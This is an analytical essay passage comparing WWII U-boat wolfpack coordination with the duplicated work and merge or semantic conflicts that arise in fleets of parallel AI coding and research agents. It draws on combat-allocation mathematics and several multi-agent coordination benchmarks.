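The salvo sank about 70 per cent more ships per boat than the real battle did, but only because the boats fired more torpedoes, each of which was no more effective. In the real battle, only 11 of the 14 boats fired at SC 107. Lloyd and colleagues also followed ten U-boats through 17 patrols and found that they fired 12 per cent of their 238 torpedoes. Another 47 per cent went unfired although the boats belonged to packs that attacked convoys. German packs therefore wasted far more by leaving torpedoes unused than by having two boats fire at one ship. The salvo would even have added some duplicated effort,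 since the tankers in the middle took several hits each.

The salvo typically sank most or all of the nine tankers in convoy TM 1. The real pack had sunk seven, so the salvo could sink at most two more.

The figure of 1.81 depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the boats start in position on both sides of the convoy, which German packs often failed to achieve. The second is that the escorts notice nothing until the boats have fired. This is realistic for SC 107, since most of its escorts had no working radar that could find a surfaced boat at night, but it would have become less realistic as the war went on.

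The simulation tests concentrated fire and provides less evidence about command than it first appears to. Lloyd and colleagues found that the result hardly depended on how far apart the boats were or how exactly they synchronised. A captain needed one simple rule: get abeam of the convoy and within range, then fire at its centre as soon as possible after the order. An on-scene commander could give that order, but most of the benefit would come from the rule. In the thesis behind the model, Lloyd varied the torpedo error, the firing range, and the convoy's speed, spacing and size. These variables all affect the shooting, but none represents a late order or a captain who misunderstands one.

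Collisions cannot occur in the model because the boats hold their places. In reality, 16 boats would have had to close up in the dark and then scatter before the escorts arrived, and the two known collisions happened during this kind of hurried movement. The boats could also have torpedoed each other, a danger that Lloyd and colleagues do not discuss. The steam torpedo that the plan required could run 13,000 yards. Two lines of boats on opposite sides of the convoy, each 8,000 yards from its centre, would be 16,000 yards apart, too far for a torpedo from one line to reach the other. At 5,000 yards, the range in one of the British wartime studies, the lines would be only 10,000 yards apart, and a torpedo that passed between the ships could hit a U-boat on the far side.

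### The price of shore control

Lockwood refused to command from Pearl Harbor partly because of naval tradition and partly because he knew how much the Allies learned from the radio traffic that Dönitz's system needed. The Allies could intercept every position report, weather report and hourly signal from a boat shadowing a convoy.

Listeners could locate a U-boat from its radio signal without decoding the message. Stations in two or more places took bearings on the transmitter, and the boat lay near where the bearings crossed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, shore stations in 1939 could place a boat only to within about 50 miles. That was enough to estimate how many boats were at sea and roughly where, but it didn't help a convoy under attack. Later the Allies fitted direction finders to the escorts, which could then go after a U-boat before it reached its attacking position.

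The British also read the messages, and in the summer of 1941 they were deciphering enough of them to steer most convoys clear of the packs. Sagerholm explains that a decrypted order was usually useful only within 48 hours. From February 1942 the Allies again had great trouble reading the traffic. Dönitz had known that someone might break the cipher, but thought it would never happen fast enough or often enough to matter. In 1940, when the packs first succeeded, the trade-off had been almost entirely in his favour.

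Lloyd and colleagues argue that a commander at sea could have used radio far less, and used short-range sets that revealed less to the enemy. Much of the radio traffic was needless, since the ace Otto Kretschmer stayed mostly silent and did very well. But a good deal of the traffic served to find convoys and gather the pack. An officer in one boat of a patrol line nearly 500 miles long would still have needed long-range reports.

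The Americans avoided most of this drawback because a few boats searched one area together. They still got help from shore. On 31 May 1944, Lockwood radioed Blair's pack about a convoy that another submarine had seen, and Blair's boats only had to listen to use the message.

### Command or pack size

American packs had a commander in the attack and German packs after 1939 did not, but they differed in much else besides.

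| | German packs | American packs |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | often a dozen or more | three or four |
| Command during the attack | none | an officer in one of the boats |
| Training as a group | none | drill before the patrol |
| Finding ships at night | mostly lookouts | radar |
| Convoys | often 30 ships or more | rarely more than 10 |
| Escorts | increasingly well equipped | little radar at first, better later |

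Any of these could explain a difference in collisions or sinkings. Radar let a captain detect another boat in the dark, whereas Trojer's lookouts aboard U-221 saw one too late. A commander also had an easier job with fewer boats, so any benefit from command might have been smaller in a pack of twenty.

An American navy research group came closest to a controlled comparison in early 1945. HistoryNet reports that the group found a pack of three could sink or damage up to 40 per cent more ships than three submarines working separately. The number of boats was the same, but the separate boats did not cooperate at all. Some of the gain must therefore have come from sharing sightings, which German packs did without anyone directing the attack. To isolate the effect of a commander, the navy would have had to compare packs of three that all shared sightings, some with a commander and some without.

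Hartmann and Blair each led three boats, and the contrast between them suggests that a commander's presence was not enough. Unlike Hartmann, Blair had drilled his crews every day on the way out, did not have to command a boat of his own in battle, and could usually get a message through.

The American packs provide very little evidence about whether a commander prevents collisions. Neither Hoffman nor HistoryNet mentions a collision between boats of the same pack, but packs that small might well have avoided collisions with nobody in charge. The 65 packs that sailed from Hawaii during the war, at three boats each, contained a total of 195 pairs of boats in the same pack, while the single German operation against HX 217 had 231 pairs. The comparison is rough, since an American pack stayed together for weeks.

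## Why agents without a coordinator choose the same task

German submarine captains chose their own targets, and how much effort they duplicated as a result is unknown. Duplicated effort is easier to calculate for AI agents. In the simplest case, several agents have the same list of equally useful and equally hard tasks, and each picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked.

### What random choice costs

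Call the number of agents n and the number of tasks m. An agent picks any particular task with probability 1/m and passes it over with probability 1 − 1/m. Since the agents choose independently, all n of them pass it over with probability (1 − 1/m)^n. At least one agent therefore takes the task with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^n. Adding this up over all m tasks gives the number that the fleet covers on average:

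m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n)

If 16 agents each pick one of 16 tasks independently and at random, they cover about 10.3 tasks on average. Nearly six tasks go untouched, and nearly six agents repeat work that another is already doing. All 16 agents would pick different tasks about once in 880,000 tries.

| Agents | Tasks | Tasks covered on average | Redundant agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
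| 8 | 16 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| 32 | 16 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| 16 | 100 | 14.9 | 1.1 |

Doubling the number of agents from 16 to 32 covers fewer than four more tasks. Lengthening the task list helps more: with 100 tasks, only about one of 16 agents is wasted on duplicate work, although there is still a 72 per cent chance that at least two agents choose the same task.

When agents pick at random from a task list, the pair count used for the submarine packs can estimate the number of clashes, because the length of the list determines the chance that two agents pick the same task. Sixteen agents make 120 pairs, and with 16 tasks each pair has a 1/16 chance of picking the same one, so on average 7.5 pairs clash.

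### The same problem with weapons

Military analysts studied this problem decades ago in the form of several weapons firing at several targets. Suppose each of S shots goes to one of T targets at random and destroys it with probability p. A given shot then destroys a given target with probability p/T, so on average T(1 − p/T)^S targets survive. Helmbold (1992), in *Foundations of the General Theory of Volley Fire*, traces this basic formula to a 1953 paper by Dixon, who applied it to waves of interceptor aircraft attacking a formation of bombers. With p = 1, the formula gives the average number of tasks left untouched when S agents each choose one of T tasks at random.

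If the shooters instead spread their fire evenly, each target receives S/T shots and T(1 − p)^(S/T) targets survive. *Probabilistic shoot-look-shoot combat models* (Bourn, 2012) gives both formulas in terms of targets destroyed and shows that no allocation fixed in advance does better than the even one. With 20 shots at 10 targets and a hit probability of 0.5, about 3.6 targets survive random fire and 2.5 survive even fire.

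Bourn mainly studies a third method, in which the shooters check the result of each shot and fire the next one only at a target that is still standing. The table compares the three methods for 20 shots at 10 targets.

| Chance that a shot destroys its target | Survivors, random fire | Survivors, even fire | Survivors, checking after each shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
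| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, switching from even fire to checking helps more than switching from random fire to even fire. So knowing what has already succeeded can help more than planning well beforehand. Checking takes time, which Bourn notes the shooters may not have, but they can fire in rounds instead of one at a time. They lose nothing by doing so as long as no surviving target gets more than one shot per round. An operator could likewise let a fleet of agents work for an hour and see which tasks are finished before starting agents on the rest.

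Starting agents at different times does not by itself stop them from choosing the same task. Helmbold calls any group of shots a volley if the shooters do not adjust to the damage already done, even if they fire over a long period. By that definition, agents that start hours apart still count as a volley if none of them checks what the others have finished.

Partial coordination removes only some of the waste. Anderson (1989), in *Heterogeneous Point Fire and Area Fire Attrition Processes*, ranks several levels of coordination, using an example with six shooters and six targets. If all six shooters choose freely, the chance that they all attack the same target is one in 7,776. At the next level, a planner decides how many shooters attack each type of target but not which target each one attacks. Two shooters sent against a type with four targets still choose the same one a quarter of the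 time. U-boat Command coordinated its boats at about this level, assigning them to convoys but not to ships.

Overlap can also occur between groups when shooters coordinate within their own group but not with other groups. If two groups of two shooters each pick two different targets at random from the same four, they cover all four only one time in six. Two departments of a company could duplicate work in the same way if each ran a well-organised fleet of agents on a shared list of tasks.

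### Copies of one model

Copies of one model that receive the same prompt and evidence tend to rank the tasks alike and choose the ones at the top, so they are likely to duplicate work more often than agents choosing at random. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theory of Scene* that when agents draw their choices independently from one shared set of probabilities, they are most likely to all choose different tasks if every task is equally likely. The average number of tasks covered is also highest in that case, because extra probability on a task that some agent will take anyway adds little.

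Identical agents that choose independently can therefore cover at most 10.3 of the 16 tasks on average. If each of the 16 agents picks the most obvious task half the time and spreads its remaining choices evenly over the other 15, the average falls to 7.3. If they all always pick the most obvious task, they cover only that one, and 15 of the agents are redundant.

Real models differ in how close they come to this extreme. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models open questions, such as to name a city or a colour. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for two people. Other copies were told they would be rewarded only if their answers differed, and they still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Two players choosing at random from four options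 would agree 25 per cent of the time, and a question such as naming a city has far more than four possible answers.

The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but a copy that reasons the same way may well pick the same obscure answer. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference. Increasing the randomness of the models' output and pairing different models each reduced agreement, but the models still agreed more often than people did. Agreement ranged from 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 per cent for Gemma3-27B. Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

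The tests by Yuan and colleagues are closer to agents at work. Two copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B, had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. They chose simultaneously and could not exchange messages, and if both chose the same target, neither got it. Agents that only reasoned about the scene and then acted took all eight in 40.7 per cent of trials. Two players picking at random from the remaining targets would finish in time in about 98 per cent, so the agents did much worse than chance. When Yuan and colleagues removed the randomness from the model's output, the agents never finished, because after each clash both revised their choice in the same way and clashed again.

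Yuan and colleagues then showed one of the two agents the list of targets in reverse order. Success rose to 94.7 per cent, because the top item was no longer the same for both. But in a companion test, where both agents had to choose the same target at the same moment, the reversed list cut success from 96.7 per cent to zero. Reversing one agent's list therefore suits work that the agents should divide, but not work that they have to do together.

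In the main test, naming the agents Leader and Follower did not solve the problem. Success rose to 99.3 per cent when Yuan and colleagues also instructed each agent to work out how to divide the whole list and take the share that went with its name. With the same instruction but no names to tell the agents apart, success was only 12.7 per cent.

More capable models may be better at finding such a difference. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible result to +1 for the best, with 0 for a standard game-theory baseline in which the players randomise independently. In games that reward different choices, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5. Two models from large companies, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline in nearly all the two-player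 games, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the players had to choose differently.

Copies with exactly the same input cannot differ that reliably. The experiment ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so they may have used those labels to take different parts. Because of the cost, Sinishaw and colleagues did not test these two models in larger teams, so the models' success with one partner does not show that 16 copies would also take different parts.

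The agents in all these tests also could not communicate, as agents in real fleets often can. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that stronger models tended to post more when groups of five agents had a message board that nobody had told them to use. But a message prevents duplication only if it names the task and the other agents read it before they choose.

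### Sixteen agents and one kernel bug

Duplication on a much larger scale occurred in February 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was for it to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agents reached that goal after two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code.

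There was no orchestrator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes into a shared version and started another task. Before starting, it claimed the task with a lock, a small file in a shared folder, and a second agent that tried to claim the same task had to pick another. The agents could communicate only through these locks and the notes they left in the project. Carlini let each agent decide what to do, and it usually took the "next most obvious" problem, which leads identical agents to choose the same task.

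Working without a coordinator did little harm for most of the project. The compiler had to pass large collections of tests, and while many were failing for separate reasons, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99 per cent of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile, such as the database SQLite.

The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was one huge task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini writes that having 16 agents did not help because each was stuck on the same task.

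He does not explain why the locks failed to prevent this. Perhaps the agents gave the same bug different names, which would have let them claim it separately. But even perfect locks would have left 15 agents waiting while one fixed the bug. The number of available tasks, m in the formula, had fallen to one, and a fleet of any size then covers only one task. Similar reasoning makes copies of a model choose alike from a long list, but it did not cause the duplication here, since sixteen different models would have hit the same bug.

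Carlini solved this by giving the agents different bugs to find. His new test randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC, an established compiler he could trust to handle them correctly, and compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again until it found the cause.

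Suppose the new compiler mishandles 100 of the kernel's files. Each agent tests it on a random 2 per cent of all the kernel's files and compiles the rest with GCC, so the new compiler's faults on those other files do not affect the test. An agent then tests about two of the mishandled files, and a second agent has only a 2 per cent chance of testing any particular one of them. Splitting the files this way let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another technique to find those.

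Like the reversed list of Yuan and colleagues, the repair changed what each agent saw without changing how it reasoned. Carlini had already done something similar to save time, with a quick test option that ran a small random sample of the tests. The sample stayed the same for each agent but differed between agents.

Whether the repair counts as coordination depends on what a coordinator has to do. Carlini gave no agent a particular bug, and the random draw could still send two agents to the same file. But he noticed that the fleet was stuck, worked out why and redesigned the test, and his account describes no agent doing this. He had also given some agents standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, because agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and others worked on speed or documentation. His part resembles that of Momsen, who worked out a drill for American packs before they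 sailed, except that Carlini stepped in halfway through.

Carlini's experiment is close to the comparison that is missing from the submarine record. The model, the number of agents and the locks stayed the same, and there was never an orchestrator. Duplication was manageable during the separate tests, overwhelming on the kernel, and manageable again after Carlini changed the test, so the lack of an orchestrator was not enough to cause it. An orchestrator might have thought of using GCC, but if it hadn't, it would have had only one bug to assign. But this was a single project, and Carlini did not count the duplicated fixes at each stage.

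### Duplicate searches under a lead agent

Agents can also duplicate work when one of them is in charge. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search at the same time and report back.

In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Like the planner in Anderson's example, the lead agent had sent several units against the same kind of target and left each to choose a specific one. Subagents given the same vague instruction are also nearly identical, and nearly identical agents are the most likely to make the same choice.

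Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Without these, the subagents duplicated searches and left gaps. The coverage formula predicts that the two will occur together, because each redundant agent is one fewer on some other task. Careful instructions were especially important because the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. Anthropic does not report how often searches overlapped before and after the change, but the example shows that having an orchestrator is not enough to prevent duplication.

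### When duplication is worth paying for

A second attempt at a task is useful if the first fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent, a gain of 25 percentage points. The same agent would have had a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task that nobody had started.

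If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a second attempt at a task adds on average p(1 − p) times that task's value, and a first attempt at a fresh task adds p times the fresh task's value. An operator with a spare agent therefore gains more by repeating a task only if that task is worth more than 1/(1 − p) times as much as the next one on the list. If half of attempts succeed, it must be worth more than twice as much. If one in ten succeeds, it need be worth only about 11 per cent more. A second agent on the same task wastes little when most attempts fail, which is why the three ways of firing gave almost the same result at a hit probability of 0.1.

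The rule applies when all the agents have to start at the same time, either because there is a deadline or because the first result would take too long to arrive. If the operator can wait, starting one agent and sending a second only if the first fails uses less compute. Simultaneous attempts also require a way to recognise a success, such as a test, or the operator ends up with several answers and can't choose between them.

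Checking is another good reason to duplicate work, but a second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. Suppose that two reviewers each miss one error in five. If their oversights are unrelated, both miss the same error only one time in 25. If they always overlook the same things, the second reviewer adds nothing. Ballestero and colleagues cite research showing that language models' wrong answers are highly correlated. The similarity that leads copies of a model to duplicate work by accident therefore probably also makes them weaker checks on each other than independent reviewers would be.

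Giving the checkers different evidence can restore some independence. In a worked example, Ballestero and colleagues imagine two firms that use AI agents to select from the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. The agents can read CVs or application letters, which are equally informative. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73 per cent of each firm's recruits are highly productive, compared with 69 per cent if both read the same kind of document. Using different documents therefore gives a modest gain without either firm having to read more.

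Extra agents are expensive, so they have to improve results enough to justify the cost. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Its multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. Some of that advantage may have come from using more tokens, since token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on another of its tests.

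The 16 agents stuck on the Linux kernel might have been worth part of their cost if Carlini had wanted 16 attempts at a difficult bug and someone had kept the fixes separate, tested them and chosen the best. Instead, the agents overwrote one another's fixes in the shared version, so the extra attempts did not even serve as a check.

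## When one agent's change breaks or erases another's

The 16 agents that fixed the same kernel bug also overwrote one another's fixes. Even when the operator has divided the task list perfectly and no work is duplicated, two agents can spoil each other's work if their tasks touch the same code.

### Merge conflicts, semantic conflicts and overwriting

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which holds its files and a history of the changes to them. With Git, the most common version-control program, each agent can edit its own copy of the project, and Git later merges the copies by comparing both with the version they started from. If only one agent changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed the same lines, or one deleted a file that the other edited, Git stops and marks the conflict for someone to resolve. Resolving a merge conflict takes time, but both versions still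 exist and the problem is hard to overlook.

In a semantic conflict, Git combines two edits without a merge conflict, but the resulting program behaves wrongly. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads and writes prices in a database. Agent A makes it faster by adding a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after its first lookup. A also changes the existing update function to delete the copy whenever the price changes. Meanwhile, agent B, working from the original program, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing them straight to the database.

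The two edits are in different places, so Git merges them cleanly. Suppose an item costs 100 and the new function lowers its price to 80.

| Step | Price in the database | Copy in the cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone looks it up | 100 | none | |
| First look-up | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update | 80 | 100 | |
| Second look-up | 80 | 100 | 100 instead of 80 |

Neither agent made a mistake, given what it could see. A's cache works only if every function that changes a price also deletes the cached copy, and A made the only such function that existed do so. B's function was correct for a program without a cache. Adding one line to B's function would fix the fault, but whoever adds it has to know about both edits. Tests can easily miss the fault because it appears only if someone has looked up the price before the bulk update. A test that changes a price and then reads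 it for the first time would pass.

Overwriting means that one agent's version replaces another's without any comparison. It happens when several agents save files in the same folder, or when one uses a Git command that forces a change through. Someone can usually recover work that an agent has committed (recorded in the project's history), but uncommitted work may be permanently lost.

The crews of two colliding U-boats knew at once that something had gone wrong, but agents may not. Two agents in a semantic conflict can both finish with every test passing, and an agent that has finished its task will not notice if another later erases the result.

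### Merge conflicts between pull requests

Merge conflicts are the easiest of these failures to count because Git detects them automatically. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests made by five coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that needs approval before it goes into the shared version of a project. About 79 per cent of those studied were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same repository.

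Xu and colleagues tried to merge one pair of simultaneous pull requests from each of 747 repositories using Git, and 716 of the pairs were still complete enough to test. Merge conflicts occurred in 19.8 per cent of the pairs written by a single product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7 per cent of those written by two different products.

The same-product and mixed pairs came from different repositories, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that copies of one agent work together better than a mixed group. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares the two in 60 repositories that had both kinds of pair. In those repositories, 17 of the same-product pairs and 26 of the mixed pairs conflicted, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.078).

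The lower rate is the relevant one for an operator running many copies of one agent. If ten pull requests were open at the same time and that rate applied to every pair, about nine of the 45 pairs would conflict. In 15 per cent of the conflicting files, both agents had created a file in the same place, which looks like duplicated effort. In another 27 per cent, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted.

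These pull requests date from 2025, and newer models handle merging better. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), fleets of 10 to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. The 80-agent fleets running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged only a small share. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents often edited shared files and still merged most of their work. The games were poor whichever model built them, even when the agents merged most of their pull requests.

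Copies of one model can also collide by choosing the same name. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop".

### Two tasks for the same code

These counts do not show whether the agents could have avoided the conflicts by coordinating. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) with ParallACT, a set of 155 pairs of coding tasks in real open-source projects. One task in each pair comes from an existing benchmark, and the other is a new request that a different programmer might have made for the same project.

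In the 85 contradictory pairs, both tasks change the same code in ways that cannot be merged mechanically, although a single version can satisfy both. One pair concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a variable name is valid. The first task is to make it reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True". The second is to add an option for accepting names with dots, such as "foo.bar". When two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked separately, the first rewrote the body of the function without the new option, and the second added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no way of merging them passed both sets. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, the result passed both sets.

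In the 70 complementary pairs, the two changes have to fit together, and neither is enough alone. One pair involved Vuls, a program that searches for known security flaws. One agent had to make Vuls recognise a type of network switch, and the other had to make it list the right software for that switch once it was recognised. The second agent did not know that anyone was working on recognition, so it wrote that part as well. The two versions caused a merge conflict, and keeping both would have listed the same hardware twice.

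A trial counted as a joint success only if the combined code passed the tests for both tasks or, in complementary pairs, a test of the two parts working together. For agents that worked in parallel, Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of combining the edits: applying both sets together, merging them with Git, and having a model resolve any remaining conflicts. The trial succeeded if any of these produced working code, so a merge conflict alone did not count as a failure.

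Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs, with these joint success rates:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Orchestrator with a worker for each task | 58% | 77% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| In parallel, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
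| In parallel, free messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| In parallel, messages at checkpoints in a shared file | 22% | 71% |
| In parallel, messages at checkpoints to an inbox | 32% | 77% |
| In parallel, messages and a copy of the other's task | 56% | 83% |

The unaware agents scored low on contradictory pairs partly because Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs whose separate reference solutions would not merge. More surprisingly, the agents gained little from knowing about each other or exchanging messages. The gains from awareness alone were small enough to be due to chance. Checkpoints with an inbox doubled joint success on contradictory pairs, but the agents that had them used nearly twice as many tokens as the unaware agents and still did much worse than two agents taking turns.

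The agents could write the code, since a single agent that could check its work against the tests solved 98 per cent of the contradictory pairs. Two parallel agents, each with the tests for its own task, solved only 38 per cent. The pattern also held for three open-weight models, each run in two agent programs on all 155 pairs. On average, one agent with both tasks solved 60 per cent of the contradictory pairs and 72 per cent of the complementary ones, while unaware parallel agents solved 19 and 53 per cent.

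In 58 per cent of the failed parallel trials on contradictory pairs, each half passed its own tests but no combination worked, and nearly all of these trials produced a merge conflict. On complementary pairs, the most common failure was instead a semantic conflict, in which the code merged cleanly but the halves used different names, function inputs or data formats. This happened in 53 per cent of the failed trials.

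### Command or shared knowledge

ParallACT also comes close to a comparison missing from the submarine record, between agents with a coordinator and agents without one. In the orchestrator trials, an agent that knew both tasks directed two workers. In other trials, two agents worked without a director, but they could exchange messages and each had a copy of the other's task. Joint success was almost the same on contradictory pairs, at 58 and 56 per cent. On complementary pairs the undirected agents did slightly better, with 83 per cent to the orchestrator's 77. For the open-weight models, the undirected agents averaged 48 per cent on contradictory pairs and 71 on complementary ones, compared with 46 and 59 for the orchestrator.

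Most of the orchestrator's advantage over unaware agents probably came from its knowledge of both tasks. But direction did save tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. On contradictory pairs, the orchestrator and its workers used 1.58 times as many tokens as a single agent, while the two undirected agents used 2.74 times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the orchestrator's workers communicated differently from the undirected pairs.

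Mediratta and colleagues designed ParallACT to represent programmers who each send out an agent without knowing about the others, so it only partly fits a fleet with one operator. A single operator has both tasks and can give them to one agent or have two agents take turns. The test is more relevant if the operator does not realise that two tasks touch the same function. It also fits an organisation whose departments each run their own agents, as in Reid and colleagues' example. Every pair of tasks in ParallACT requires coordination, so the joint success rates do not measure how often an ordinary fleet would encounter such a pair.

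### What messages fail to settle

The agents in ParallACT discussed the contested code in 88 per cent of their conversations about contradictory pairs, and reached a concrete agreement about it in 59 per cent. But they mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit, by which time an agent may already have settled on a design.

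Some runs also failed because agents changed variable names or the style of quotation marks, even though they kept to a sound design they had agreed on. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code.

Agreeing on who would edit the contested code worked better. When the agents had copies of each other's tasks, they named an owner for that code in 85 per cent of their conversations about contradictory pairs, and conflicts fell from 67 to 18 per cent of runs. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the rest. Part of that difference may be because agents find it easier to name an owner when the tasks are easier to reconcile. In 15 per cent of the conversations, one agent took on both tasks, which solves the problem but leaves the other with nothing to do.

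An earlier benchmark, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that messages between agents can prevent merge conflicts without making the combined program work. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same project. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly raise the success rate for any of them.

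Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write there. An agent that announces which lines it will change makes a merge conflict less likely. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29 per cent of trials, compared with 52 per cent for other pairs. In one failed trial, however, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

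Late reading cannot fully explain these failures, because CooperBench put each message into the other agent's next prompt. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. The most common cause, accounting for 42 per cent, was that one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. In another 32 per cent, an agent had not done what it promised. The agents could not see each other's files, so neither could check whether the other had kept a promise.

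On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Three agents form three pairs and four form six. If each pair had an independent 68.6 per cent chance of being compatible, success would have fallen further, to about 32 and 10 per cent. Larger groups may have had more features to get right, so some of the decline could have occurred even with perfect coordination.

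### Why one test finds almost no interference and another finds it almost everywhere

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure semantic conflicts in isolation. They count a failure as interference only if a test passes with each edit alone and fails with the two combined, which requires running every test on every version. At first they ran each separate edit only against its own task's tests, but ran the merged code against all the tests. An edit that broke the other task's test by itself therefore looked like interference. Correcting this and discarding the agents' changes to the tests removed nearly all the interference they had found in past changes to real software.

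Those past changes came from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Xia and colleagues found 417 pairs of changes that edited at least one file in common, and had AI agents redo the two tasks in each pair separately from the same starting point. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, where a single test failed.

In a second set of tasks, they changed 12 real helper functions in Django. They renamed a function, added a required input, or changed the type of result it returned. An agent that did not know about the change then wrote code using the function. Git merged the edits cleanly, but they interfered with each other in 105 of 108 runs.

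The second rate is so high because of how Xia and colleagues built the tasks. Each change broke code that used the function in the old way, and the agent's task required it to use that function. An agent that didn't know about the change could hardly avoid failing.

The first rate is low partly because Django's developers had reviewed and accepted both changes in every pair. They had probably removed any incompatibility between the two, so the agents received tasks already known to be compatible. Xia and colleagues also discarded pairs whose original changes caused a merge conflict, which eliminated about 36 per cent of the candidates in one batch. Many of the remaining pairs may have involved the same file without depending on each other.

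The tests may also have missed some interference, because developers had written them for one change at a time and they would not necessarily exercise both together. In the price example, only a test that looked up a price, ran the bulk update and looked up the price again would find the fault.

Neither rate measures how often a fleet will produce semantic conflicts. Xia and colleagues argue that measuring this would require records of what parallel agents wrote before anyone reviewed or repaired it. The two results do suggest that sharing a file is a weak warning sign, while changing a function that another agent is about to use is a strong one.

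A short, accurate description of the change to the function made a large difference, and 89 of 108 runs succeeded when the agent received one. The conditions were much easier than in ParallACT, because Xia and colleagues generated the message themselves from a change that was already complete. Agents in ParallACT had to describe plans that might still change, and the recipient might not read the message in time. An operator might therefore gain more by circulating descriptions of finished changes than by asking agents to discuss their plans.

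### Mistaking another agent's work for an error

In these experiments, the agents mostly spoiled each other's work without targeting it, which is not friendly fire. Evidence of friendly fire comes from the ParallACT trials in which two agents took turns editing the same files.

In some of these trials, the agent could see only the current state of the files. In others, it also received a history of the other agent's edits. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines that the previous agent had just added. Overwrites rose from 15 per cent of hand-offs without the history to 30 per cent with it, although the researchers had expected the history to protect earlier work. In trials with two turns each, the history also raised the share of runs in which one agent put back lines that the other had removed, from 15 to 39 per cent.

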